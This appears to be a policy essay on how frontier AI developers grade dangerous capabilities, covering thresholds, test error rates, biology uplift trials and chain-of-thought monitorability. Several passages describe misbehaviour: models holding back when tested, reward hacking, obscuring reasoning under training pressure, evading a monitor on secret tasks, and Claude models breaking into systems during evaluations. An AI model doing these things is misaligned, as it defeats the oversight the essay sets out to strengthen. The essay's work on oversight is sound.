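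The choice of baseline matters because small increases add up. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 4 percentage points over the last. A developer that regards 5 points as significant would pass all five if it compared each with its predecessor. If it instead used a fixed baseline from before the first model, the second would exceed the threshold, and the fifth would be 20 points above the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also says that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards.

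According to the Forum, developers apply a second threshold to the risk that remains after safeguards. None of the four companies gives a number for this threshold. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind asks whether the risk is at an acceptable level, and Anthropic's recommendations call for a strong argument.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

A developer could instead start with how much harm it is willing to risk and work back to a capability, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) also start from a tolerable level of risk. They translate it into a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, paired with a minimum standard that safeguards must meet once a model reaches that threshold.

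In an example with invented numbers, a developer decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful destructive attack on power companies. It estimates that ten groups attempt such an attack each year. The model can therefore add at most about 1 in 10,000 to each group's chance of success.

Each group must enter the company's office network, break into the system that controls the grid, and do damage before the operators stop it. If 20 per cent of groups manage the first stage, 2 per cent of those the second and 5 per cent of those the third, a group's chance of success is 0.20 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 in 10,000.

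The second stage is the bottleneck, and the developer assumes that the model helps only there. If the model raised the success rate at this stage from 2 to 3 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 2 to 3 in 10,000, which would use up the whole allowance. The capability threshold is therefore a 3 per cent chance that attackers using the model break into the control system, and a cautious developer might set its alert at 2.5 per cent.

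| Input | Invented value | Where a real value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable added risk per year | 1 in 1,000 | A value judgement |
| Attempts per year | 10 | Largely a guess |
| Success at entering the office network | 20% | A rough estimate from past attacks |
| Success at doing damage in time | 5% | Largely a guess, since there are few cases |
| Success at the bottleneck without the model | 2% | A trial, if the test system is realistic |
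| Success at the bottleneck with the model | Must stay below 3% | The same trial, with the model |

The guesses have a large effect on the threshold. It drops from 3 to 2.2 per cent if 50 groups make an attempt each year instead of ten, and rises to 7 per cent if only two do. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that the model might encourage more groups to try.

Even the inputs that a trial could measure are hard to estimate precisely. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 3 per cent success rate from a 2 per cent one would take about 3,800 participants with the model and as many without it. A developer would have to substitute an easier task, and then guess how performance on that task relates to a real attack.

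### Which kind of threshold is better?

Koessler and colleagues find capability thresholds more practical than risk thresholds because a company can test a model's abilities without knowing how many terrorists there are. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds an effective compromise, and they are the most common kind in published frameworks. Another possible trigger is the computing power used in training, but the Forum regards it as at best a first filter because newer methods can produce dangerous models with less of it.

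The Forum objects that relying on capability alone can miss how people will use a system after release, as the Shanghai cyber scores did for open-weight models. Tests also don't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

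A risk threshold limits the harm itself and makes different precautions comparable. In the power-company example, halving the number of attempts would offset doubling the help the model may give each group. A capability threshold doesn't show this trade-off.

The objection is that the estimates may be too poor to use, because AI developers lack the records of past failures that aviation regulators have, and may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen. A precise-looking figure could hide this uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that deciding how much risk is tolerable should involve discussion well beyond the developers.

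But capability thresholds also depend on these guesses. A company that sets its threshold at significant help for novices has made an unwritten assumption about how many people would misuse that help and how much damage they could do. Capability thresholds are still the better choice for daily decisions, but developers should publish a rough risk calculation behind each one so that outsiders can see which guesses it depends on.

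Two companies already mix the approaches. Meta's threat scenarios tie a model's abilities to particular outcomes, although realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels for misuse by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm combines the probability of harm with its size, so strictly speaking the company has to estimate risk to know whether a model has reached the capability level. It gives no figure for how much additional harm is enough to reach that level.

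### How much help is "significant"?

Most of the thresholds depend on an adjective or adverb, such as "significant". Suppose that in a trial 5 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with ordinary resources, and 10 per cent complete it with the model. One reviewer could call this significant because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because nine in ten novices still failed. The word sets no cutoff that would settle the disagreement. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" all require developers to use judgement, and that this makes companies harder to compare.

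OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber has the same difficulty. It is unclear whether a model that builds working exploits for six of 20 well-protected systems has succeeded against "many", or whether a model that an engineer restarts twice after it gets stuck has worked without human intervention. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the High threshold as "pretty vague" and the Critical one as apparently extremely high. It adds that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work, and High is mostly about automation.

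The company that built the model settles these questions. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but its final decision rests on "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind likewise says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

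Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a precise rule based on the wrong test could be worse than a loose one. But companies can be more exact when they choose to be. For novel weapons, Anthropic explains in footnotes that a catastrophe means something at least comparable to COVID-19, that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and that a "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. It doesn't explain what "significantly" means in the threshold for known weapons.

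The developers set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and not all of them give a number. Google DeepMind's first level applies when AI has made progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is whether a model can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress, the model would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI test, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times as fast was "substantially" faster.

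Numerical thresholds can still be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic described its threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic rewrote the definition to make clear that it meant the rate of progress.

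## How much can a grade be trusted?

A grade can mislead even when its threshold is clear. Sorting risks into a few levels discards information about their size, and the tests behind a grade may not show what a model can do. Safety engineers and bank regulators have worked on these problems for much longer than AI developers have, and the regulators have calculated how often their own traffic-light system gives the wrong colour.

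### What a colour leaves out

Many organisations grade risks with a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or name for each cell. The usual measure of a risk's size is its probability multiplied by its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher grade than a larger one.

The simplest matrix has four cells. Suppose an assessor scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A risk is low if both scores are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise.

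| Risk | Probability | Severity | Product | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but mild | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| Moderate on both scales | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |

An organisation that dealt with medium risks first would start with the smaller of these two. The scores in each row add up to 0.75, and the matrix ranks every pair of low and medium risks with that total in the wrong order. A low risk must have both scores between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is more than 0.125. A medium risk has one score above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is less than 0.125. Ranking these pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

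Cox says matrices can be "worse than useless" for risks like these, where severity falls as probability rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that such risks are common, because risk management has made the most serious hazards rarer.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks get the top frequency rating, but a single ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is graded medium and the second high. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

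Adding a third colour helps only partly. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the proof that a consistent matrix needs a colour between red and green. At a minimum, every red risk should be larger than every green one, so red and green cells can't share an edge. Risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid. Wherever that curve crosses a shared edge, part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell below, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

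Two further consistency rules leave only one way to colour a grid of nine cells. The top corner is red, the lowest row and column are green, and the rest is yellow. If the cells are of equal size, a green risk can be as large as 0.33 (a probability of 0.33 times the maximum severity of 1), while yellow risks start at 0.11. A green risk can therefore be almost three times as large as a yellow one. An event of the greatest possible severity would be green even at a probability of just under one in three, which hardly anyone would accept for a catastrophe.

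Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The low grade covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but every medium risk was larger than every low one. They produced a reversal only when they added hypothetical infections that followed the same pattern. They would still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative estimates, but AI developers rarely have the data for those.

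Most AI frameworks grade a model's abilities without multiplying probability by severity, so Cox's reversal doesn't arise in the same form, but their grades still lose detail. In the Shanghai laboratory's CyBench test, a model stayed green whether it solved none of the 40 challenges or 16 of them. A developer deciding how soon to test again, or how much to spend on safeguards, needs to know how far a model is from the threshold, and the colour alone doesn't show this.

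Sharp boundaries also create a strong incentive to grade borderline cases lower. In car safety, according to Krisper, moving a hazard from the highest safety level to the next one down can halve the effort of developing the product. An AI developer whose model is just above a threshold has a similar incentive.

### A traffic light with known error rates

Bank supervisors have graded banks' own market-risk models green, yellow or red since the 1990s. The Basle Committee, made up of supervisors from the main financial centres, set out the rules in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an exception, and the supervisor counts the exceptions over about 250 trading days, roughly a year. Up to four is green, five to nine is yellow, and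 ten or more is red.

Even a sound model will have some exceptions, on average 2.5 a year. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number. If p is the chance of an exception on any one day, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a sound model, p is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1, 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. They add up to 89.2 per cent, so a sound model leaves the green zone by bad luck in 10.8 per cent of years. For a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions, p is 0.02, and the same five probabilities add up to 43.9 per cent. This faulty model stays green almost half the time.

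| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The table shows false alarms (sound models graded outside green) and misses (faulty models graded green). Moving the boundary of the green zone reduces one error but increases the other. If yellow began at seven exceptions, false alarms would fall to 1.4 per cent, but the model with a 2 per cent exception rate would stay green 76.4 per cent of the time. The Basle Committee rejected a single pass mark because no cut-off keeps both errors low.

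The committee used the colours to assign the burden of proof. In green, the supervisor normally does nothing. In yellow, the supervisor presumes that the bank must hold more capital, but the bank can avoid this by showing that its model is sound. The increase grows with each exception, so the difference between four and five exceptions matters less than it would under a simple pass mark. In red, the increase is almost automatic, because a sound model produces ten exceptions only about three times in 10,000.

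These error rates assume that exceptions are independent. A market crash can cause several within days, and the committee allowed for this in rare cases. It also acknowledged that the test could not reliably separate good models from bad ones, but preferred a clear, imperfect rule to pure judgement. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a later version that took effect in 2022, keeps the same boundaries and renames yellow as amber.

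### How often would an AI test give the wrong grade?

Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts. Its estimated success rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent. If the threshold were 50 per cent, the model's true success rate could be well below or well above it.

The error rates can be calculated with the same formula as the Basel ones. Suppose the developer raises the grade when a model succeeds in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would trigger a false alarm in about 15 per cent of tests, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would wrongly receive the lower grade in about 17 per cent. With 100 attempts and a cut-off of 50, false alarms would almost disappear and wrongly low grades would fall below 2 per cent.

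DeepSeek-R1's CyBench result has the same problem. The model solved 10 of 40 challenges, which earned it a green grade because the yellow line is at 40 per cent. If the 40 are treated as a random sample of similar challenges, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 13 to 41 per cent. A model with a true success rate of about 40 per cent could therefore have been graded green by chance.

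A low success rate isn't always reassuring, either. An attacker whose model succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 tries, if the attempts are independent and failure doesn't alert the defenders. A developer therefore has to decide whether the success rate per attempt or the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds is what matters for the threat.

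OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't state in their frameworks how often their tests would flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. They couldn't give a complete figure, because they have hardly any real attacks to check their grades against, whereas a bank can check every day whether its losses exceeded its estimate. But they could calculate the sampling error and publish the number of attempts, the interval around each score, and the chance that a model just over the threshold would have passed. Without these, readers can't tell whether a low grade reflects strong evidence or a small test.

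### When more testing doesn't help

Repeating a test reduces only random error. If the test is biased, a hundred attempts will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

One source of bias is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's full ability and so make it look safer than it is. Ziosi and colleagues observe that what a frontier model can do depends on its context, prompts and tools. The effect can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions with the help of AI models, and the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them.

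How hard testers should try depends on the attacker they have in mind. An unskilled attacker would presumably use the model badly, so a trial with ordinary novices measures a realistic threat. The trial stops being realistic if somebody publishes better prompts or builds a tool that does the prompting. To measure the threat from a skilled team, the developer needs testers who are at least as good at using the model as that team.

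Results can also be biased if the model recognises that it is being tested. It might behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately perform badly. If it would succeed in 60 per cent of real attempts but holds back to 20 per cent whenever it detects a test, every additional run makes the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Making tests look like ordinary use reduces the problem, but the model may still recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

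Tests can also become too easy. Zhang and colleagues cite a virology test on which a leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Once models score that high, a higher score is little evidence that a new model can do something the last one couldn't. Such tests helped show that weaker models were safe, because a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide an attack. When every new model passes, developers can only report that they can't rule out the danger.

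### From test scores to real help

Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the model would help someone carry out an attack. This matters most in biology, where an attacker has to do physical work, and it was one reason the Shanghai laboratory left its biology grades unresolved. Two studies with AI models from mid-2025 show how large the difference between scores and practical help can be.

Zhang and colleagues studied tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).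 On three of the four tests with expert scores, participants with AI models beat experts who had only the internet. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves, and the staff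 who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

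People with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.42-fold. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included a somewhat lower success rate, no effect and more than a doubling.

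The participants' records help explain why the results differed from those of the computer-based study. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models lost confidence in them, while confidence rose in the group without access.

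The trial was too weak to show that AI gave no real help. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three, more often than the Basel test misses a bank model with twice the proper rate of exceptions.

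The researchers had planned for much higher numbers, assuming that 18.8 per cent of novices would finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, which was also too high. Both groups expected AI to at least double the number who succeeded, and it did not. Developers rely on similar expert judgement when their tests are inconclusive, and these errors are a reason to treat it with care.

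The laboratory trial deserves more weight than any written test for a threshold about novices, because it measured something close to the feared outcome, but it has considerable limits. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended, by which time developers had released newer models. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

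### Grading up when the evidence is unclear

Developers often have to choose a grade before such evidence exists. In July 2025, while Hong's participants were still in the laboratory, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI applied the High safeguards even though it said in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

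In a precautionary designation like this, the developer gives a model the higher grade because the evidence can't exclude it. Anthropic did much the same two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was that, in the company's own trials, the model had given notable help with acquiring biological weapons.

The case for precaution depends on how the harm from grading a model too low compares with the harm from grading it too high. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. The higher grade is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. A developer with inconclusive tests can rarely claim to be 95 per cent sure that its model is harmless.

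The later laboratory results don't settle whether ChatGPT agent's High grade was a false alarm. They suggest that models of that generation gave novices modest help with most tasks, but they can't rule out a doubling. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help, which has no number to compare these results with.

Grading a model High as a precaution can lead to stronger filters that block legitimate biologists. It also makes the grade harder to interpret, because High can then mean either that a model has shown a dangerous ability or that nobody could rule it out. If the developer doesn't say which, outsiders can't judge a later decision to lower the grade. A company may still release a model graded High if it adds safeguards, but a Critical grade would require it to halt development. Its caution at High is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave at Critical.

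In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements are compatible, because a model meets CB-2 only if it can replace a well-resourced team's scarce experts. A model could save such a team months of work and still leave it dependent on those experts. But it is hard to tell when a model has replaced them. If a team that would have needed four specialists can manage with two, one assessor could say that the model has replaced scarce experts, and another could say that the team still needs them.

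The grade mattered because crossing CB-2 would have obliged Anthropic to extend strong protections to more kinds of use. Under a presumption like the one in Basel's yellow zone, a finding of significant uplift would have triggered those protections unless Anthropic could show that the model was below the threshold. That would be difficult to show by experiment, because a suitable trial would need many well-funded teams, some with specialists and some without. Even a trial with 153 novices was too small to detect a doubling of the odds.

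## Can training techniques be graded as well as models?

The grades described so far measure what a finished model can do. But some training techniques make a model harder to oversee, however capable it is. Two models could get the same scores on every biology and cyber test even if people could follow the reasoning of only one of them. A scheme that graded only capabilities would give both the same grade, although the developer would be much less likely to catch misbehavior in the model whose reasoning people can't follow.

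Current reasoning models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4o to check a more advanced model for reward hacking during its training on coding tasks. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught it much more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs.

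*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with co-authors from several leading developers, gives two reasons why this works. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all the work internally. On easier tasks, it tends to write them down even though it doesn't need to. Both reasons depend on how developers train and build their models, and Korbak and colleagues warn that either could stop being true.

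### Two candidates for a red grade

One technique that could be graded is rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model gains nothing directly from making its reasoning look good if the grader scores only the result, but if the grader scores the reasoning too, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then detect fewer problems even though the model had just as many.

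The other candidate is an architecture that lets a model reason at length in internal states that nobody can read. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have to use their written text as working memory for any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps. Researchers have tried designs that carry out such a series in the model's internal numbers instead, which is known as latent reasoning. A model built this way might not need to write anything down, so its developer could become unable to read its reasoning even if training had never rewarded the model for hiding it.

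Neither technique is certain to do net harm. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make the model considerably safer. They suggest a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

In early experiments that rewarded models' reasoning, some models learned to obscure what they were doing, while others kept their reasoning readable. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an explanation that sorts rewards into three classes. This classification is the closest thing so far to a three-level grade for a training technique.

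The reward has two parts. The output reward depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and it shapes the reasoning the model actually has to do. The reasoning reward depends only on the written text. The important question is whether a model can earn both rewards and still describe its reasoning accurately.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
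|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that scores well also makes the model better at the task | A reward for logically sound steps | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and still describes the reasoning accurately | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the reasoning that the task rewards | A penalty for reasoning about cheating, on a task where cheating scores best | Falls |

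To test the predictions, the researchers trained language models on different pairs of rewards in two tasks. One required tracking a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The other involved inserting a hidden security flaw into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the flaw. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn from, so some earlier experiments may have found no damage because the pressure on the models was too weak.

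The experiments support the red class better than the green one. Aligned rewards did not reduce monitorability, but this is weaker than the predicted improvement. Both settings were also much simpler than the mix of tasks companies use to train their leading models.

A developer couldn't turn the three classes into a fixed list of permitted and forbidden techniques, because each class describes a pair of rewards. A penalty for long reasoning might be harmless on a task that takes only a few steps. In the coin-flip task, one such penalty was classed as in conflict, because the shortened text no longer showed clearly what the model was tracking. The developer would have to grade each combination of task and reward separately.

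The developer would also have to know what the output reward actually encourages. Suppose a coding task has faulty tests that a model can pass by cheating. A penalty for reasoning about cheating then conflicts with the output reward, but it wouldn't if only honest work could pass the tests. A developer that hadn't noticed the fault would put the penalty in the wrong class. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as a cause of lost monitorability in their own right.

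The classes don't help with the other candidate for a red grade, a new architecture, because they depend on the model's reasoning being readable, and a new architecture's reasoning might not be.

### Ban the technique or test the model?

A developer could ban specific techniques, or it could permit any technique as long as the resulting model passes monitorability tests. One proposed rule of the second kind would allow a developer to use a model internally only if the model can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. Testers would first have to make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities. The monitor could use any method the developer uses in practice, including tools for interpreting the model's internal states.

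The best argument for testing is that it measures what people care about. Researchers disagree about whether supervising a model's reasoning harms oversight, and about whether interpretability tools could make up for unreadable reasoning. If those who expect oversight to keep working are right, their models should pass. A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the failure.

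Testing can also catch causes that a list of banned techniques would miss. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model's outputs can indirectly affect its reasoning, because the same parts of the model often produce both. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, suspects that this has happened at Anthropic. One of its researchers guesses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that direct grading of the reasoning is not the main cause. A company could therefore comply fully with a ban and still produce a model that is hard to monitor.

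Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave extra training to three test models with degraded reasoning. The training aimed to increase the mutual information between the models' reasoning and their output, which is how much an observer can learn about one from the other. It recovered most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models whose reasoning was undamaged. Three test models are limited evidence for a general rule, but a permanent ban on a technique would be hard to justify if developers could reliably undo its effects.

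The main objection to a test-based rule is that it applies too late, when the company already has a finished model it wants to use. Its staff could argue that the testers tried unrealistically hard, or that a better monitor makes up for a less readable model. If the model failed, the company might have to repeat the training run without the offending technique. Developers do sometimes undo training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of work on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. But repeating a whole run costs far more, so a company would be tempted to patch the model with a little extra training. Only a good test could distinguish such a patch from the kind of repair Anwar and colleagues describe.

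Tests also cover only the behaviours their designers thought of. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The risks of a new architecture could be even harder to detect. The design might barely affect the first model that used it but let hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation. By the time tests showed a problem, the company might have invested too much in the architecture to abandon it.

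A ban avoids these difficulties because the company decides before spending the money. The best objection is that a ban could rule out something valuable, such as the kind of supervision that Korbak and colleagues think might make models safer.

The case for a ban is therefore stronger for architectures than for rewards. Engineers can estimate in advance how much reasoning a design allows outside the written text, and replacing the design later means training a new model. The effect of rewarding the reasoning depends on the task, and more training may reverse it. For rewards, a presumption that a developer could overturn with evidence would suit better than a flat ban. Developers would need tests in either case, since complying with a ban doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is still readable.

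OpenAI has published a set of these tests and included the results in its reports on several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rule would also need a pass mark, but Korbak and colleagues said in 2025 that it was unclear how much monitorability is enough.

An average score could also hide problems on particular tasks. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning, their reasoning text became shorter during training and monitorability fell. More capable models will probably be able to do more tasks with less reasoning. The finding also predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how well a monitor can follow OpenAI's newest models.

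OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. But it costs more to run, and OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax".

### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) would have companies disclose how their architectures affect monitorability, so that outsiders can join the debate before a risky design becomes standard. It would not require a ban or a pass mark.

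Companies would regularly publish their models' opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without producing anything readable. An outside evaluator would verify the figure. To protect trade secrets, a company could state it as a multiple of the depth of a publicly available model. The evaluator might not need to see the architecture, because interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

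The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company uses only internally. Redwood includes prototypes partly because a design is easier to abandon early.

Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability, for example every six months. They would give the full results to outside experts, who would run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would clear one, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability.

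The proposal would help whichever rule a company chose. Outsiders could use the depth figures to check whether the company had kept to a ban, and the policy would set the standard of evidence before the company had to decide about a particular model. But a company could also publish a permissive policy and follow it. The depth measure also has gaps. Redwood notes that AI agents could communicate in a form people can't read by sharing parts of their internal memory, with only a small increase in depth.

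### When developers broke their own rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the graders used in reinforcement learning, but both have accidentally exposed it. Keeping it hidden matters more as the companies rely more on monitoring. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was expanding monitoring during model development.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the clearest account. Anthropic said it does not train models against monitors that read their reasoning, but listed two exceptions. It had used filters with access to the reasoning to select some training examples from earlier models. A technical error had also exposed the reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes involved office work, the use of graphical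 interfaces and a few scientific and technical tasks. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task alongside its main one, Mythos Preview with long reasoning succeeded undetected 3.8 per cent of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error had some effect on such abilities, but a more capable model might have improved without it.

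Redwood Research counts two more incidents at Anthropic. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

According to Redwood, checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error more than 99 times in 100. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

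In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect such mistakes, scanned its past training runs, and found that some graders had access to the reasoning of recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. If specialists who follow the subject closely could not tell that OpenAI had broken its rule, other outsiders are unlikely to.

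OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees. Its author writes that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news had caused him.

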